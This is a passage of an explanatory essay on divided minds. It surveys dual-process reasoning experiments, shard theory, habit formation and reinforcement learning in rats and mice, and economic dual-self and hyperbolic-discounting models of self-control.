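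Even so, 71 per cent of participants accepted the argument. Only 10 per cent accepted another argument of the same form, which concluded that some millionaires are not rich people. But logic also affected their answers. When the conclusion was believable, 89 per cent accepted a valid argument and 71 per cent an invalid one. When it was unbelievable, 56 per cent accepted a valid argument and 10 per cent an invalid one.

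The most famous problem of this kind asks how much a ball costs if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The most common answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball costs *x* cents, the bat costs *x* + 100, so 2*x* + 100 = 110 and *x* = 5.

Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman all explain such mistakes in roughly the same way. A Type 1 process quickly produces a default answer, which a Type 2 process may or may not correct. Evans and Stanovich point out that people who have to hurry, or to remember something else at the same time, become less logical and more swayed by their beliefs. If these demands only made people guess, their beliefs should have influenced their answers less.

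### Features that come apart

The strong theory requires the features in each bundle to occur together, and they often don't. An experienced driver changes gear quickly and with little effort, as System 1 should, but does it on purpose and can stop at will, as System 2 should. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul raised this objection in 2009. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) similarly argued in *The Mythical Number Two* that sorting all mental processes into two types lacks empirical support, contradicts well-established findings and is internally incoherent.

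Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer had stated the objection numerically. Six yes-or-no features can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and if the bundles were real, only two of those combinations should ever occur. Evans and Stanovich reply that no dual-process theorist predicted such a neat pattern, and that probably no theory in psychology could pass such a test. Pennycook and colleagues (2018) likewise replied in *The Insidious Number Two* that Melnikoff and Bargh were attacking a view that dual-process theorists had themselves rejected.

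This reply protects the weaker theory, but it makes "Type 1" little more than a name for whatever doesn't need working memory. Not needing working memory doesn't make processes the same kind of thing, just as lacking a backbone doesn't make jellyfish and beetles the same kind of animal. Evans and Stanovich include in Type 1 some emotional processes, inborn modules, conditioned responses, and skills practised until they need no thought. They accept that these may have different origins and work differently in the brain, and Stanovich calls them a "set of systems".

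### First answers under a deadline

On the standard explanation, people solve these problems by correcting an intuition, so those who end up right should usually start out wrong. Earlier studies had found that right answers take longer, but someone can think slowly without ever considering the wrong answer.

Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, therefore asked 419 people recruited online, across four experiments, to answer each problem twice. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, then saw the problem again and took as long as they liked. Half the problems were syllogisms, and the other half concerned someone picked at random from a group, such as 995 engineers and 5 boxers. Participants had to judge whether the person, described as strong, was more likely to be an engineer or a boxer. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but engineers outnumber boxers by 199 to 1, so a boxer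 is more likely only if strength is more than 199 times as common among boxers as among engineers.

The first experiment relied on instructions to answer quickly. The second imposed a deadline of three seconds, which was about how long other people had needed just to read the last part of a problem and click on something. In the third, participants had to remember a pattern of four dots while they gave their first answer, and the fourth combined the dots with the deadline. The results for problems with a conflict, averaged over the experiments, were:

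| First answer | Final answer | Group problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 57% | 48% |
| Right | Right | 30% | 42% |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 6% |
| Right | Wrong | 3% | 4% |

The top row fits the standard explanation, because most people who start with a wrong intuition never correct it. The second row is surprising, because 75 per cent of the correct final answers in the group problems, and 88 per cent in the syllogisms, had been correct at the first response. Neither the deadline nor the dots made these quick correct answers less common.

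With only two options, some people must have been right by luck. Bago and De Neys also gave participants problems without a conflict, where the stereotype or belief points to the right answer, and the errors on these allow a rough correction for luck. About 8 per cent of first answers were wrong in the group task and 23 per cent in the syllogisms. If all these errors were guesses, about as many guesses would have been right. Subtracting these lucky guesses from the 33 and 46 per cent of first answers that were right on the conflict problems leaves about a quarter in each task, which is still more than twice the share of answers that people corrected on reflection.

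It is harder to say what the quick reasoners were doing. The clock started only when the last line of a problem appeared, so they had already had a few seconds to look at the premises of a syllogism. In the group problems, they could have picked the group with the bigger number without any grasp of probability. Recent papers disagree about this. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* concludes that people can pick up the logical structure of such problems intuitively. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* considers whether they rely on superficial matches instead, and *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* is subtitled "All heuristics, no logic".

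The bat-and-ball problem has caused a similar dispute. In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) ran seven studies of the problem and again questioned whether people must correct a wrong first answer to reach the right one. In *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd reviews a reply to this work by Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick, who ran 59 studies with more than 70,000 participants. They accept that some people solve the problem without reflection but doubt that most successful solvers do. In Byrd's own research, where people think aloud, the share of right answers given without reflection ranges from about 20 to 80 per cent and is highest for the bat-and-ball problem.

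Meyer and Frederick also found that slow thinking often fails to help. After they told participants that 10 cents was wrong, nearly half of those online still gave that answer. Many people know they got it by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10. So a typical System 1 mistake can come from a conscious calculation, and it can persist after a direct invitation to think again.

### Intuitions of different strengths

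In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) argues that the standard theory has trouble explaining why anyone ever starts to deliberate. If intuition could not produce the right answer, a person with a wrong intuition would have no sign that it was wrong. A supervisor in the mind could detect the error, but only if it already knew the right answer, which brings back the homunculus.

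De Neys's revised model needs no supervisor. A problem can set off several intuitions at once, some logical and some not, each with its own strength. According to the summary in *The Dual Process model*, a study of how people judge whether an act was intentional, deliberation becomes more likely as the strengths get closer. Suppose "10 cents" has a strength of 9 for most adults and "5 cents" a strength of 1. They say 10 cents at once and feel sure of it. For a mathematics teacher the strengths might be 2 and 8, and the teacher says 5 cents just as quickly. Someone with strengths of 6 and 5 hesitates and starts to work the problem out. That person may then reject the stronger intuition, or may only find reasons for it, much as the split-brain patient found a reason for choosing the shovel.

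Comparing two strengths is simple enough for one of Dennett's stupid committee members to do. The model also fits the finding that people who answer a conflict problem wrongly tend to be slower and less confident than they are on a problem without conflict. But if theorists could choose the strengths after seeing the answer, the model would explain any answer, so they need a way to measure the strengths beforehand. They also need to explain where the strengths come from. Practice is the obvious candidate, since Evans and Stanovich count well-practised rules as Type 1.

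The revised model still separates intuition from deliberation, but De Neys says the argument doesn't depend on whether they differ in kind or only in degree. In a commentary, Dunn (2023) sees little reason to keep the distinction and would treat reasoning as a decision that weighs many cues. Frankish (2023), in *Toward dual-process theory 3.0*, keeps the two systems but proposes that System 1 starts, generates and sustains System 2 thinking. If so, deliberation is something the fast processes do together rather than the work of a separate part.

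Newer experiments also favour a less sharp division. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, told 128 people to decide either intuitively or deliberately. The instructions substantially changed how long people took and how conscious the decision felt, but a single model, in which pieces of information activate one another until the network settles, could account for both kinds of decision. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* reaches a similar conclusion about people who differ in how reflective they are.

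### Why conflict doesn't give a number

The syllogism experiments found two influences on people's answers, logic and belief, because the experimenters varied those two things. If they had also varied how politely the argument was worded, they might have found a third influence, but that would not have been evidence of a third system. Evans and Stanovich concede that conflict between logic and belief alone shows only two sources of variation in the answers, not two processes. Their case for two types of thinking rests on further evidence from time pressure, brain scans and intelligence tests.

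That evidence is better, but one process could produce much of it. Suppose a person adds up evidence for and against a conclusion, as in Verbruggen's account of the crisps and the carrot. The evidence from belief arrives almost immediately, while the evidence from logic takes longer to work out and uses more memory. Someone who has to answer early will then rely less on logic and more on belief, as people did in the experiments. People with better working memory will usually do better, and a scanner may well show extra activity in some areas while the logical evidence is being worked out. Two processes could also produce these results, so we can't use them to decide which account is right.

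Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, adds that observing one process interfere with another reveals little about how the second would work by itself. Asking people to judge arguments about cigarettes and millionaires may therefore be a poor way to learn how they reason when belief and logic agree, as they usually do outside a laboratory.

The theorists themselves differ on how many parts there are. Stanovich divides Type 2 thinking into an "algorithmic" mind, which can hold back an automatic response, and a "reflective" mind, which decides when to do so. Adding the set of autonomous systems makes at least three parts, or dozens if each system is counted separately. The count depends on what the theorist wants to explain. Plato's argument from thirst left the number of parts open in the same way.

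### Counting shards

The division into fast and slow cuts across the one that shard theory makes. Evans and Stanovich mention supermarkets as places that arrange their floors to exploit quick, automatic responses, and it is tempting to assign the shopper's love of sweets to System 1 and the detour to System 2. But a drinker can plan a binge days ahead, and someone who has eaten carefully for years may pass the sweets without a thought. The same value can work through a quick response or a long plan. On shard theory this is to be expected, since rewards can strengthen deliberate thoughts as well as habits. (Neuroscientists draw a related distinction between learning with and without a model of the world.)

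Shard theorists group influences by their history and context. This is better than grouping them by speed or consciousness, because it refers to a cause and doesn't fix the number of parts in advance. It still doesn't determine how many parts there are, because histories and contexts can be more or less similar. Suppose a boy's parents have praised him for sharing with his sister, his cousins and his classmates. The definition doesn't settle whether he has one shard for sharing or three.

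An experiment could make the question less arbitrary. The adults around him could stop praising him for sharing with classmates but keep praising him for sharing with other people. If he became less generous to everyone by the same amount, it would be reasonable to count one shard. If he changed only towards his classmates, it would be reasonable to count more than one. He might also become much stingier at school and slightly stingier at home, and then the count would depend on how large a difference the researchers required for a second shard. Even a change at home would not prove that both kinds of sharing came from one shard, since the boy might have concluded that adults no longer cared about sharing.

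Researchers could copy a trained AI system's network, change one reward in the copy's further training, and measure every other behaviour before and after. They could repeat this for each reward and record how far each change spreads. A developer choosing rewards could use that record to see what else a change would affect, without knowing how many shards there were.

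## Habits, reward learning and the selection of actions in the brain

Neuroscientists who study reward also distinguish two ways of controlling behaviour. They classify an action by whether it depends on wanting its outcome, not by its speed or whether it is conscious, and they can test this in rats.

### The devaluation test

The psychologist Edward Thorndike held that a reward stamps in a link between a situation and a response. On this view, a rat trained to press a lever for food does so in response to the lever, without expecting food. Edward Tolman thought that animals also learn what their actions lead to. Both theories predict that a hungry rat will press the lever, so watching it press can't show which is right.

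Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them another food for free. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the others an equally strong aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others. No food arrived during this test, so the rats couldn't have learned from it that pressing produced a food they now disliked, and must already have known which food the lever produced.

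Tolman was right about these rats, but later experiments showed that Thorndike was right about rats that had practised for much longer, which kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. Drummond and Niv (2020), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, call an action goal-directed if it changes when its outcome loses value or stops following from it, and habitual if it doesn't.

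Brain damage can impair habitual and goal-directed control separately. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, part of a group of deep brain structures called the basal ganglia, stay goal-directed even after long training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, act habitually even after moderate training. These results are better evidence for two parts than a conflict between logic and belief is. A single process that became more rigid with practice could explain the effect of training, but it would have trouble explaining why one injury removes the rigidity and another removes the flexibility.

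### Learning with and without a model

Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), explained the two kinds of control by two methods from reinforcement learning. A model-based learner uses a world model to work out what each action would lead to and what that would be worth. A model-free learner stores a single number for each action in each situation, which is the total reward it expects to follow. After each action it corrects the number:

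new *Q* = *Q* + *α*(*r* + *Q*′ − *Q*)

Here *Q* is the stored value of the action just taken, *r* is the immediate reward, and *Q*′ is the stored value of the best action available next. The learning rate *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much each experience changes *Q*. The part in brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between what the learner got and what it expected. Many cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, seem to signal this error.

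Suppose a rat presses a lever that drops a pellet into a tray, then reaches in and eats the pellet. Eating is worth 1, *α* is 0.5, and both stored values start at 0.

| After trial | Value of pressing | Value of reaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Many | about 1 | about 1 |

On the first trial, pressing leads only to a full tray, which has no value yet, so the value of pressing stays at 0. On the second trial, reaching is worth 0.5, and half of that passes back to pressing. The value spreads backwards from the food one step at a time.

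Now suppose the rat falls ill after eating pellets in its home cage, and a pellet becomes worth 0 to it. A model-based rat can work out that pressing leads to a pellet it doesn't want. A model-free rat still has a value of 1 for pressing, with no record that this value came from pellets. Even if the pellets kept coming, the model-free rat would be slow to adjust. On the first trial, the value of reaching would fall to 0.5, but the value of pressing would stay at 1 because the rat had updated it before eating the pellet. The value of pressing would fall to 0.75 on the second trial.

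Looking up a stored value is easy, but the value is accurate only after a lot of experience. Planning makes better use of limited experience, but it takes effort, and errors build up with every step the planner looks ahead. Daw and colleagues therefore proposed that each system estimates how uncertain its own values are, and that the system with the lower uncertainty controls the action.

This rule explains why practice produces habits, and why rats that work two levers for two different foods stay goal-directed for longer, since their experience is split between the levers. It also fits an odd result that Drummond and Niv describe. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When they were tested after eating their fill, they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. Pulling the chain is only one step from the food, so its consequences are easier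 to foresee. Apparently the same rat could press the lever out of habit and, moments later, decide whether to pull the chain based on its goal.

Daw and colleagues give a more definite rule for arbitration than Freud or shard theory does, and it only requires comparing two uncertainties. But they devised it to explain results that were mostly already known. They also admit that the evidence about distance from the reward is weaker than the rest. In one experiment they relied on, the effect was significant only when the analysis pooled several groups of rats.

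### Stale popcorn and five failed experiments

People seem to have habits of the same kind. Drummond and Niv give the example of someone who has moved house and, while talking to a friend, takes the old turning on the way home from work. The familiar junction triggers the turn, and the conversation takes up the attention needed for planning. By the same reasoning, moving to another city should end the habit, because the person no longer passes the junction that triggers it.

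*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes a field experiment with stale popcorn that comes close to a devaluation test. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more stale popcorn than other people did in a cinema, but not in a meeting room. A greater liking for popcorn can't alone explain this, because they would then have eaten more in both places.

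This is good evidence that context matters, but the researchers could only study habits people already had. To show that practice causes habits, an experimenter has to create one, which De Wit and colleagues tried and failed to do five times.

In the first experiment, 74 students learned to press pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students they had done so. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 per cent on average, and students who had practised 33 times with each signal were not significantly more likely to keep pressing than those who had practised twice. The second experiment used unpleasant noises and up to 96 practice trials per signal. In the third, people earned coins, some of which became worthless in an imaginary stock market crash.

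The last two experiments repeated the only published success, a 2009 study in which people pressed keys for snacks and three days of training made them less sensitive to devaluation than one day did. De Wit's team tested 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. People who trained for three days pressed an average of about 8,600 times in New York and 11,400 in Amsterdam, while those who trained for one day pressed about 2,000 times. Then everyone ate as much as they wanted of one snack. Both groups pressed less for it afterwards, and longer training made no significant difference. In each city, the results were nearly four times as likely if the length of training didn't matter as if it did.

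These failures don't show that people lack habits. Participants did press somewhat for snacks they no longer wanted, and three days may be too short to form a strong habit. In one diary study, a new habit took 66 days to form on average, with a range of 18 to 254. The experimenters also reminded participants every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more snacks, which may have kept participants thinking about the goal.

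Other researchers have since had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a phone game and found that longer training produced habits. But the most engaged players, who got more training and more rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responses after about an hour, although the researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one experiment and 30 per cent in another.

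These tasks may not all measure the same thing. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) studied 220 people using six tasks meant to measure habits. People's choices in one task were almost unrelated to their choices in another, and the highest correlation between their response times was 0.20. Model-free learning is no better as a measure of habit. De Wit and colleagues cite studies in which it was unrelated to how people responded to devaluation, and in the phone study it was associated with goal-directed behaviour. There is little support for equating habits in people with model-free learning, though the brain may well have separate systems.

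### Habits from repetition

*The Addict in Us all* cites a definition of habits as responses "activated automatically by the context cues that co-occurred with responses during past performance". Pope and Turner's definition of a shard is close to this, but refers to past reinforcement rather than past performance. If repeating an action is enough to strengthen it, a person's history of rewards can't fully explain their habits.

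The idea that repetition forms habits is old. In The Brown Daily Herald's *study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019), the psychologist Elliot Ludvig recalls that Thorndike also had a "law of exercise", which held that doing something makes a person or animal more likely to do it again. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Ludvig built a computer model on this principle in 2019. According to the University of Warwick's *Train the brain to form good habits through repetition*, their simulated rodents chose between two levers, only one of which could give a reward. When the experimenters moved the reward to the other lever, rodents with brief training switched, but those with long training kept choosing the old one. The simulation shows that repetition could produce stubborn habits, but not that it does so in real animals.

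*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which mice heard a burst of high or low tones that signalled whether to go left or right for a reward. In the ventral striatum, dopamine responded to reward as the standard theory predicts. In the tail of the striatum, it responded to the mouse's movements and hardly at all to whether a reward followed.

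The researchers argue that this second signal is an action prediction error, the difference between what the mouse does and what its past choices in that situation predict. If those choices predict a left turn with a strength of 0.6 and the mouse turns left, the error is 0.4, whether or not the turn is rewarded. The dopamine signal shrank as the mice learned, and was smaller when a mouse had just made the same choice after the same sound. It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change it.

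When the researchers triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made a choice, the mice became more likely to repeat that choice after similar sounds. The mice did not come to prefer a place where they received the stimulation, so the stimulation probably didn't reinforce the choice by being pleasant. A shard theorist could still call the signal a reward, since Turner uses the word to mean whatever reinforces behaviour, not pleasure. But then doing something would count as a reward for doing it, and the theory would predict much less about which values a given upbringing produces.

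Repetition alone can't teach a learner the task. In Greenstreet's computer model, a learner with only action prediction errors never mastered it, because it started by choosing at random and kept repeating those random choices. A reward-based learner had to find the right answers first. The results in mice fitted this account. Silencing cells in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but consistently larger effects once the mice were right more than about 65 per cent of the time. Reward seems to determine which habits form, while repetition helps to preserve them. In primates, associations stored in the corresponding area can last more than 100 days without reinforcement.

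Nebe and colleagues found a weaker effect of repetition in people. In one task, two shapes had equal value (five points, for example), but one usually appeared beside a three-point shape and the other beside a seven-point shape. People trying to earn points therefore chose the first much more often. When they saw the two together after five days of training, they tended to prefer the one they had chosen more. This effect was only about a tenth as strong as the effect of points.

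In a second task, people followed instructions about which shape to pick and received no reward. When they could later choose freely, they slightly favoured the shape they had picked more often, but the effect was barely significant. Repetition did not make people like a shape more in either task. Repetition may change what people do without changing what they care about, at least over a few days and with objects as uninteresting as geometric shapes.

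Dopamine also seems to help animals learn about things that have no reward value. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards. In shard theory, these two kinds of learning are different processes, self-supervised learning and reinforcement. The results are compatible with this, but they suggest that the brain may use some of the same machinery for both.

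### What a habit is about

Habits fit the part of shard theory that describes learned influences tied to particular cues. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with two levers learned habits that depended on which signal was present and that persisted after the food lost its value. They fit less well with Pope and Turner's examples, in which people come to care about things in the world, such as a friend or a drink of juice, because the number that the model-free rat stores for pressing a lever doesn't represent food or anything else.

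Pope and Turner define a value as any contextual influence on decisions, so the habit still counts as one. But people wouldn't ordinarily say that a cinema-goer who absently finishes a bucket of stale popcorn values stale popcorn. The definition covers both caring about something and doing something out of habit, and the devaluation test shows that one can exist without the other.

Shard theory can describe both kinds of rat. A goal-directed rat has a food shard, which bids for plans that the world model expects to lead to food. Illness weakens the shard, and the rat presses the lever less. A habitual rat has a simpler shard that responds to the lever. But Daw and colleagues can predict which kind a rat will be from the amount of training, the number of outcomes and the distance from the reward. Shard theory doesn't yet predict when a shard will be about an object and when it will only be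 a response to a cue.

The goal-directed rat is also a problem for any theory in which reinforcement acts only on what the animal was doing and thinking at the time. Researchers often make the food unattractive in the rat's home cage, where there is no lever, but the rat presses less as soon as it is back at the lever. The change must be in the rat's idea of the food, which it uses in both places. Pope and Turner's claim that shards can refer to objects in a world model fits this finding better than Thorndike's theory does. But the finding also means that an experience in one context can immediately change a value in another, so values are sometimes less local than shard theory's emphasis on context suggests.

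Turner's note restricts the argument about reward to model-free methods, but "model-free" there describes how training adjusts an agent. A neural network trained this way might still learn to predict consequences and plan with them, so it need not be like the habitual rat.

### Bids in the lamprey's brain

A reader of Pope and Turner's 2022 essay noticed that shards bidding for plans resemble the brain of the lamprey, a parasitic fish, as Stephan Guyenet describes it in *The Hungry Brain*. A lamprey can't flee from a predator and build a nest at the same time, so its brain needs some way to choose.

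In Guyenet's account, different regions of the pallium, which corresponds to the cortex in mammals, specialise in different behaviours, such as tracking prey, clinging to a rock or fleeing. Each region sends a bid to the striatum. A bid's strength depends on the surroundings and the state of the body, so a nearby predator produces a very strong bid to flee and a weak one to build a nest. The basal ganglia inhibit all the behaviours by default. When the striatum selects the strongest bid, the basal ganglia stop inhibiting that behaviour and keep blocking the others.

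The idea that the basal ganglia select actions extends beyond lampreys. In *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) report that many researchers believe these structures help to select actions through learning. The reader took the resemblance as independent support for shard theory. It does make competition between parts more plausible, but any animal with one body and several things to do needs some way of choosing, and engineers have given robots similar selection mechanisms. In shard theory, shards are learned, but a lamprey probably doesn't have to learn to flee, so the competition could exist even if none of the competitors were shards.

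The lamprey's rule may also be wrong for human plans. Suppose the shopper's sweets shard bids 5 for the short route past the shelf, while the health shard and the money shard each bid 3 for the detour. If the strongest bid wins, the shopper takes the short route. If bids for the same plan add up, the detour wins by 6 to 5. Pope and Turner say a plan has to integrate several conflicting shards, which sounds more like adding. People seem to let several small reasons outweigh one large one, so if the human striatum picks only the strongest bid, something must combine the reasons before the bids reach it.

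## Economic models of self-control and the experiments that test them

Economists have written explicit rules for one common conflict, between a small reward now and a larger one later. Their standard model treats a person as a single agent who discounts the future at a constant rate. If delaying a reward from this year to next cuts its value by 10 per cent, each further year of delay cuts the remaining value by 10 per cent. Two rewards a year apart therefore keep the same relative value however far away they are, so the person never changes their mind just because time has passed. Such a person would have no reason to join a Christmas savings club, which ties up money until December, or to keep alcohol out of the house.

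### A planner and a doer

Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin explained these precautions by comparing a person to a firm. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, which they circulated in 1977 and published in 1981, divides the person into a "planner", who cares about the person's whole life, and a "doer", who cares only about the present. The planner is like an owner whose employee has other priorities. It can restrain the doer through willpower, which is unpleasant, or through rules that leave the doer fewer options, such as never shopping while hungry.

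An earlier economist, Robert Strotz, had described a conflict between today's self and tomorrow's. In the planner-doer model, the two selves exist at the same time, so it is a plural model in the full sense. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Richard H. Thaler* (2017), the background paper for the prize, credits it as the first dual-self model of self-control.

Thaler and Shefrin's model predicts that a compulsory pension will raise a person's total savings. In the standard model, someone who has to put 100 into a pension can save 100 less elsewhere. In theirs, saving through the pension takes no willpower, so the person doesn't cut other saving by the same amount. A 2014 study of Danish savers by Raj Chetty and colleagues found that automatic contributions did raise total savings, but also that most of the savers were passive and hardly adjusted to anything. That passivity could explain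 the rise without dividing the person into a planner and a doer.

Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi's Save More Tomorrow programme has the same ambiguity. Employees agree in advance to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. The programme substantially increased savings, especially when an adviser offered it in person. Since nobody gives up money today, the doer has nothing to object to. But take-home pay also never falls, and people who join tend to remain enrolled through inertia, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from solving a self-control problem.

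### What it costs to resist

A more exact version came from Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, which appeared in its final form in 2006. A patient long-run self faces a series of short-run selves, each of which lives for one period. All of them enjoy the same things, but the short-run selves don't care about the future. In each period the long-run self can change what the short-run self wants, at a cost to both, and the short-run self then acts. In the simplest version, the person behaves so as to maximise

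Σ *δ*ᵗ [*u*ₜ − *γ*(*m*ₜ − *u*ₜ)]

Here *u*ₜ is the enjoyment the person gets in period *t*, and *m*ₜ is the most they could have had then. The discount factor *δ* sets how much the next period counts compared with this one, and *γ* is the utility lost to the effort of resisting, per unit of enjoyment forgone.

Suppose someone can have 10 units of enjoyment now or 12 in the next period, with *δ* at 0.95 and *γ* at 0.3. The 12 units are worth 0.95 × 12 = 11.4 today, but resisting the 10 units subtracts 0.3 × 10 = 3, leaving 8.4, so the person takes the 10. Now suppose the person makes a binding choice one period earlier. Neither option offers anything immediately, so there is nothing to resist. The 10 units are worth 9.5 and the 12 units 10.83, so the person commits to the 12.

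The model also explains why people avoid temptations they would have resisted. With *γ* at only 0.1, waiting is worth 11.4 − 1 = 10.4, so the person waits for the 12. One period earlier, however, waiting without a commitment is worth 9.88, and a binding commitment to wait is worth 10.83. The shopper may therefore take the detour around the sweets even if they are sure they would walk past without buying any.

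This success doesn't require two selves. Fudenberg and Levine prove that, under their assumptions, the game between the selves always has the same outcome as a single decision-maker would reach by maximising the formula above. They find the language of selves suggestive but say that one self with two interacting subsystems would do equally well. We can't tell from choices alone which description is correct. The formula does help with arbitration, because it specifies how much weight temptation carries.

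In the model, a saver whose enjoyment rises with the logarithm of spending saves a fraction *δ* / (1 + *γ*(1 − *δ*)) of wealth each period. With the numbers from the first example, this is 93.6 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for a person without temptation, so spending is more than a quarter higher. Fudenberg and Levine then let the saver visit a bank before going to a nightclub. There is nothing to buy at the bank, so the saver withdraws exactly the sensible amount and can spend all of it at the club without using self-control. A saver who unexpectedly won a small cash prize at the club would spend it all that evening, but would leave most of the same sum in the bank if it were paid into the account.

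The dual-self model accounts for a puzzle about gambling. Many people would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that if someone refused this bet at every level of wealth up to $350,000, the standard theory implies that with $340,000 they would also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670, a bet hardly anyone would turn down. In the model, a clubber with $300 in their pocket compares the small bet with the $300, and losing a third of the evening's money matters more than a slightly larger gain. The same person compares the large bet with their life savings and accepts it.

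A rival model, "quasi-hyperbolic" discounting, gives identical answers here. It multiplies the value of everything that isn't immediate by an extra factor, *β*, on top of the usual discounting. In the first example, a control cost of *γ* = 0.3 has the same effect as dividing the value of waiting by 1.3, so *β* = 1 / (1 + *γ*), or about 0.77.

The dual-self model is also too sensitive to timing, as Fudenberg and Levine (2012) concede in *Timing and Self-Control*. If the short-run self cares only about the current period, a cake that arrives one period later doesn't tempt it at all, even if a period lasts a second. They fix this by letting the short-run self look slightly ahead, and they add a mental resource whose level depends on how much self-control the person has recently used.

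### Ainslie's market of interests

George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who began with experiments on pigeons, rejects the division into a patient part and an impulsive one. His online overview, Picoeconomics, describes a person as a population of "interests". An interest is the set of mental processes a person has learned because those processes obtained a particular reward, much as the coal interest in politics consists of whoever profits from coal. One interest might be in drinking and another in avoiding hangovers. Interests all form in the same way, and they compete for control based on how much reward each is expected to bring.

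The conflict comes from the way rewards lose value with delay. Ainslie and Monterosso, in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, use a formula from the psychologist James Mazur:

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

In the hyperbolic model, *V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*), where *V* is the present value of a reward, *A* is its value without delay, *D* is the delay, and *k* measures impatience. A graph of *V* against *D* is a hyperbola. If *k* = 1 per day, which is very impatient, a person choosing between 50 now and 100 in three days values the 100 at only 100 / 4 = 25 and takes the 50. Adding ten days to both delays reduces the values to 50 / 11 = 4.5 and 100 / 14 = 7.1, so the person prefers the 100. The preference switches when the smaller reward is two days away. With constant-rate discounting, the extra ten days would reduce both values by the same proportion, and the preference wouldn't change.

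An interest that is winning today can therefore expect to lose later, so it has to act in advance. The sober interest can pour the whisky away in the morning, or it can rely on a personal rule, which Ainslie explains as a bargain between the person's present and future selves. Someone who has decided not to drink on weekdays may see tonight's drink as a sign of what they will do on other nights. If they give in now, they will expect to give in again, so all the benefits of future sobriety depend on tonight's choice.

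A numerical example shows why this could work. Suppose the choice between 50 and 100 comes up once a week for four weeks, and the first 50 is one day away. Taken alone, the first 50 is worth 25 and the first 100 is worth 20, so the person would choose the 50. But if one decision settles all four weeks, the smaller rewards are worth 35.9 in total and the larger ones 37.4, so the same person waits every time. Under constant-rate discounting, adding more weeks would never reverse the preference.

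Ainslie explains self-control without a separate faculty of willpower, and has a good objection to theories that include one. If willpower is like a muscle, something has to decide when to flex it, and Ainslie (2003), in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, asks why the same person's muscle should be strong against food but useless against cigarettes. On the bargaining account, the person still trusts their rule about food but has broken the one about cigarettes too often to expect to keep it. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, reach a similar result without a market of interests. In their model, people can't remember their past motives well, so they judge their willpower by what they did, and each lapse sets a bad precedent.

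Rules also have drawbacks. In *Picoeconomics*, Ainslie points out that a clear rule may work better than a wiser but vaguer one, such as "stop when no longer hungry", which is too easy to bend. Someone who depends heavily on a rule also has a motive not to notice breaking it. Ainslie calls this repression, giving Freud's term a more definite explanation, though not one that is much easier to test.

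### Pigeons, rats and savers

Pigeons discount like this too. Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, let six hungry birds choose between a small amount of food and a larger amount that came four seconds later. Every trial lasted 60 seconds, so choosing the earlier food didn't bring the next trial sooner. The birds took the small amount when it was available at once, but switched to the larger as the experimenters lengthened the wait for both, up to 12 seconds for the smaller one.

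In an earlier experiment, from 1974, Ainslie gave ten pigeons a way to commit in advance to waiting for a larger reward. Pecking a key brought a little food immediately, and leaving it alone brought more food later. Most of the birds pecked the key on over 95 per cent of trials. Ainslie then added a differently coloured key that came on earlier and whose only effect was to stop the tempting key from appearing. Three of the ten birds learned to peck it consistently, but not when it had no effect on the later temptation. Three birds are not many, but they are enough to show that a change in the relative value of two rewards can produce precommitment without a far-sighted planner.

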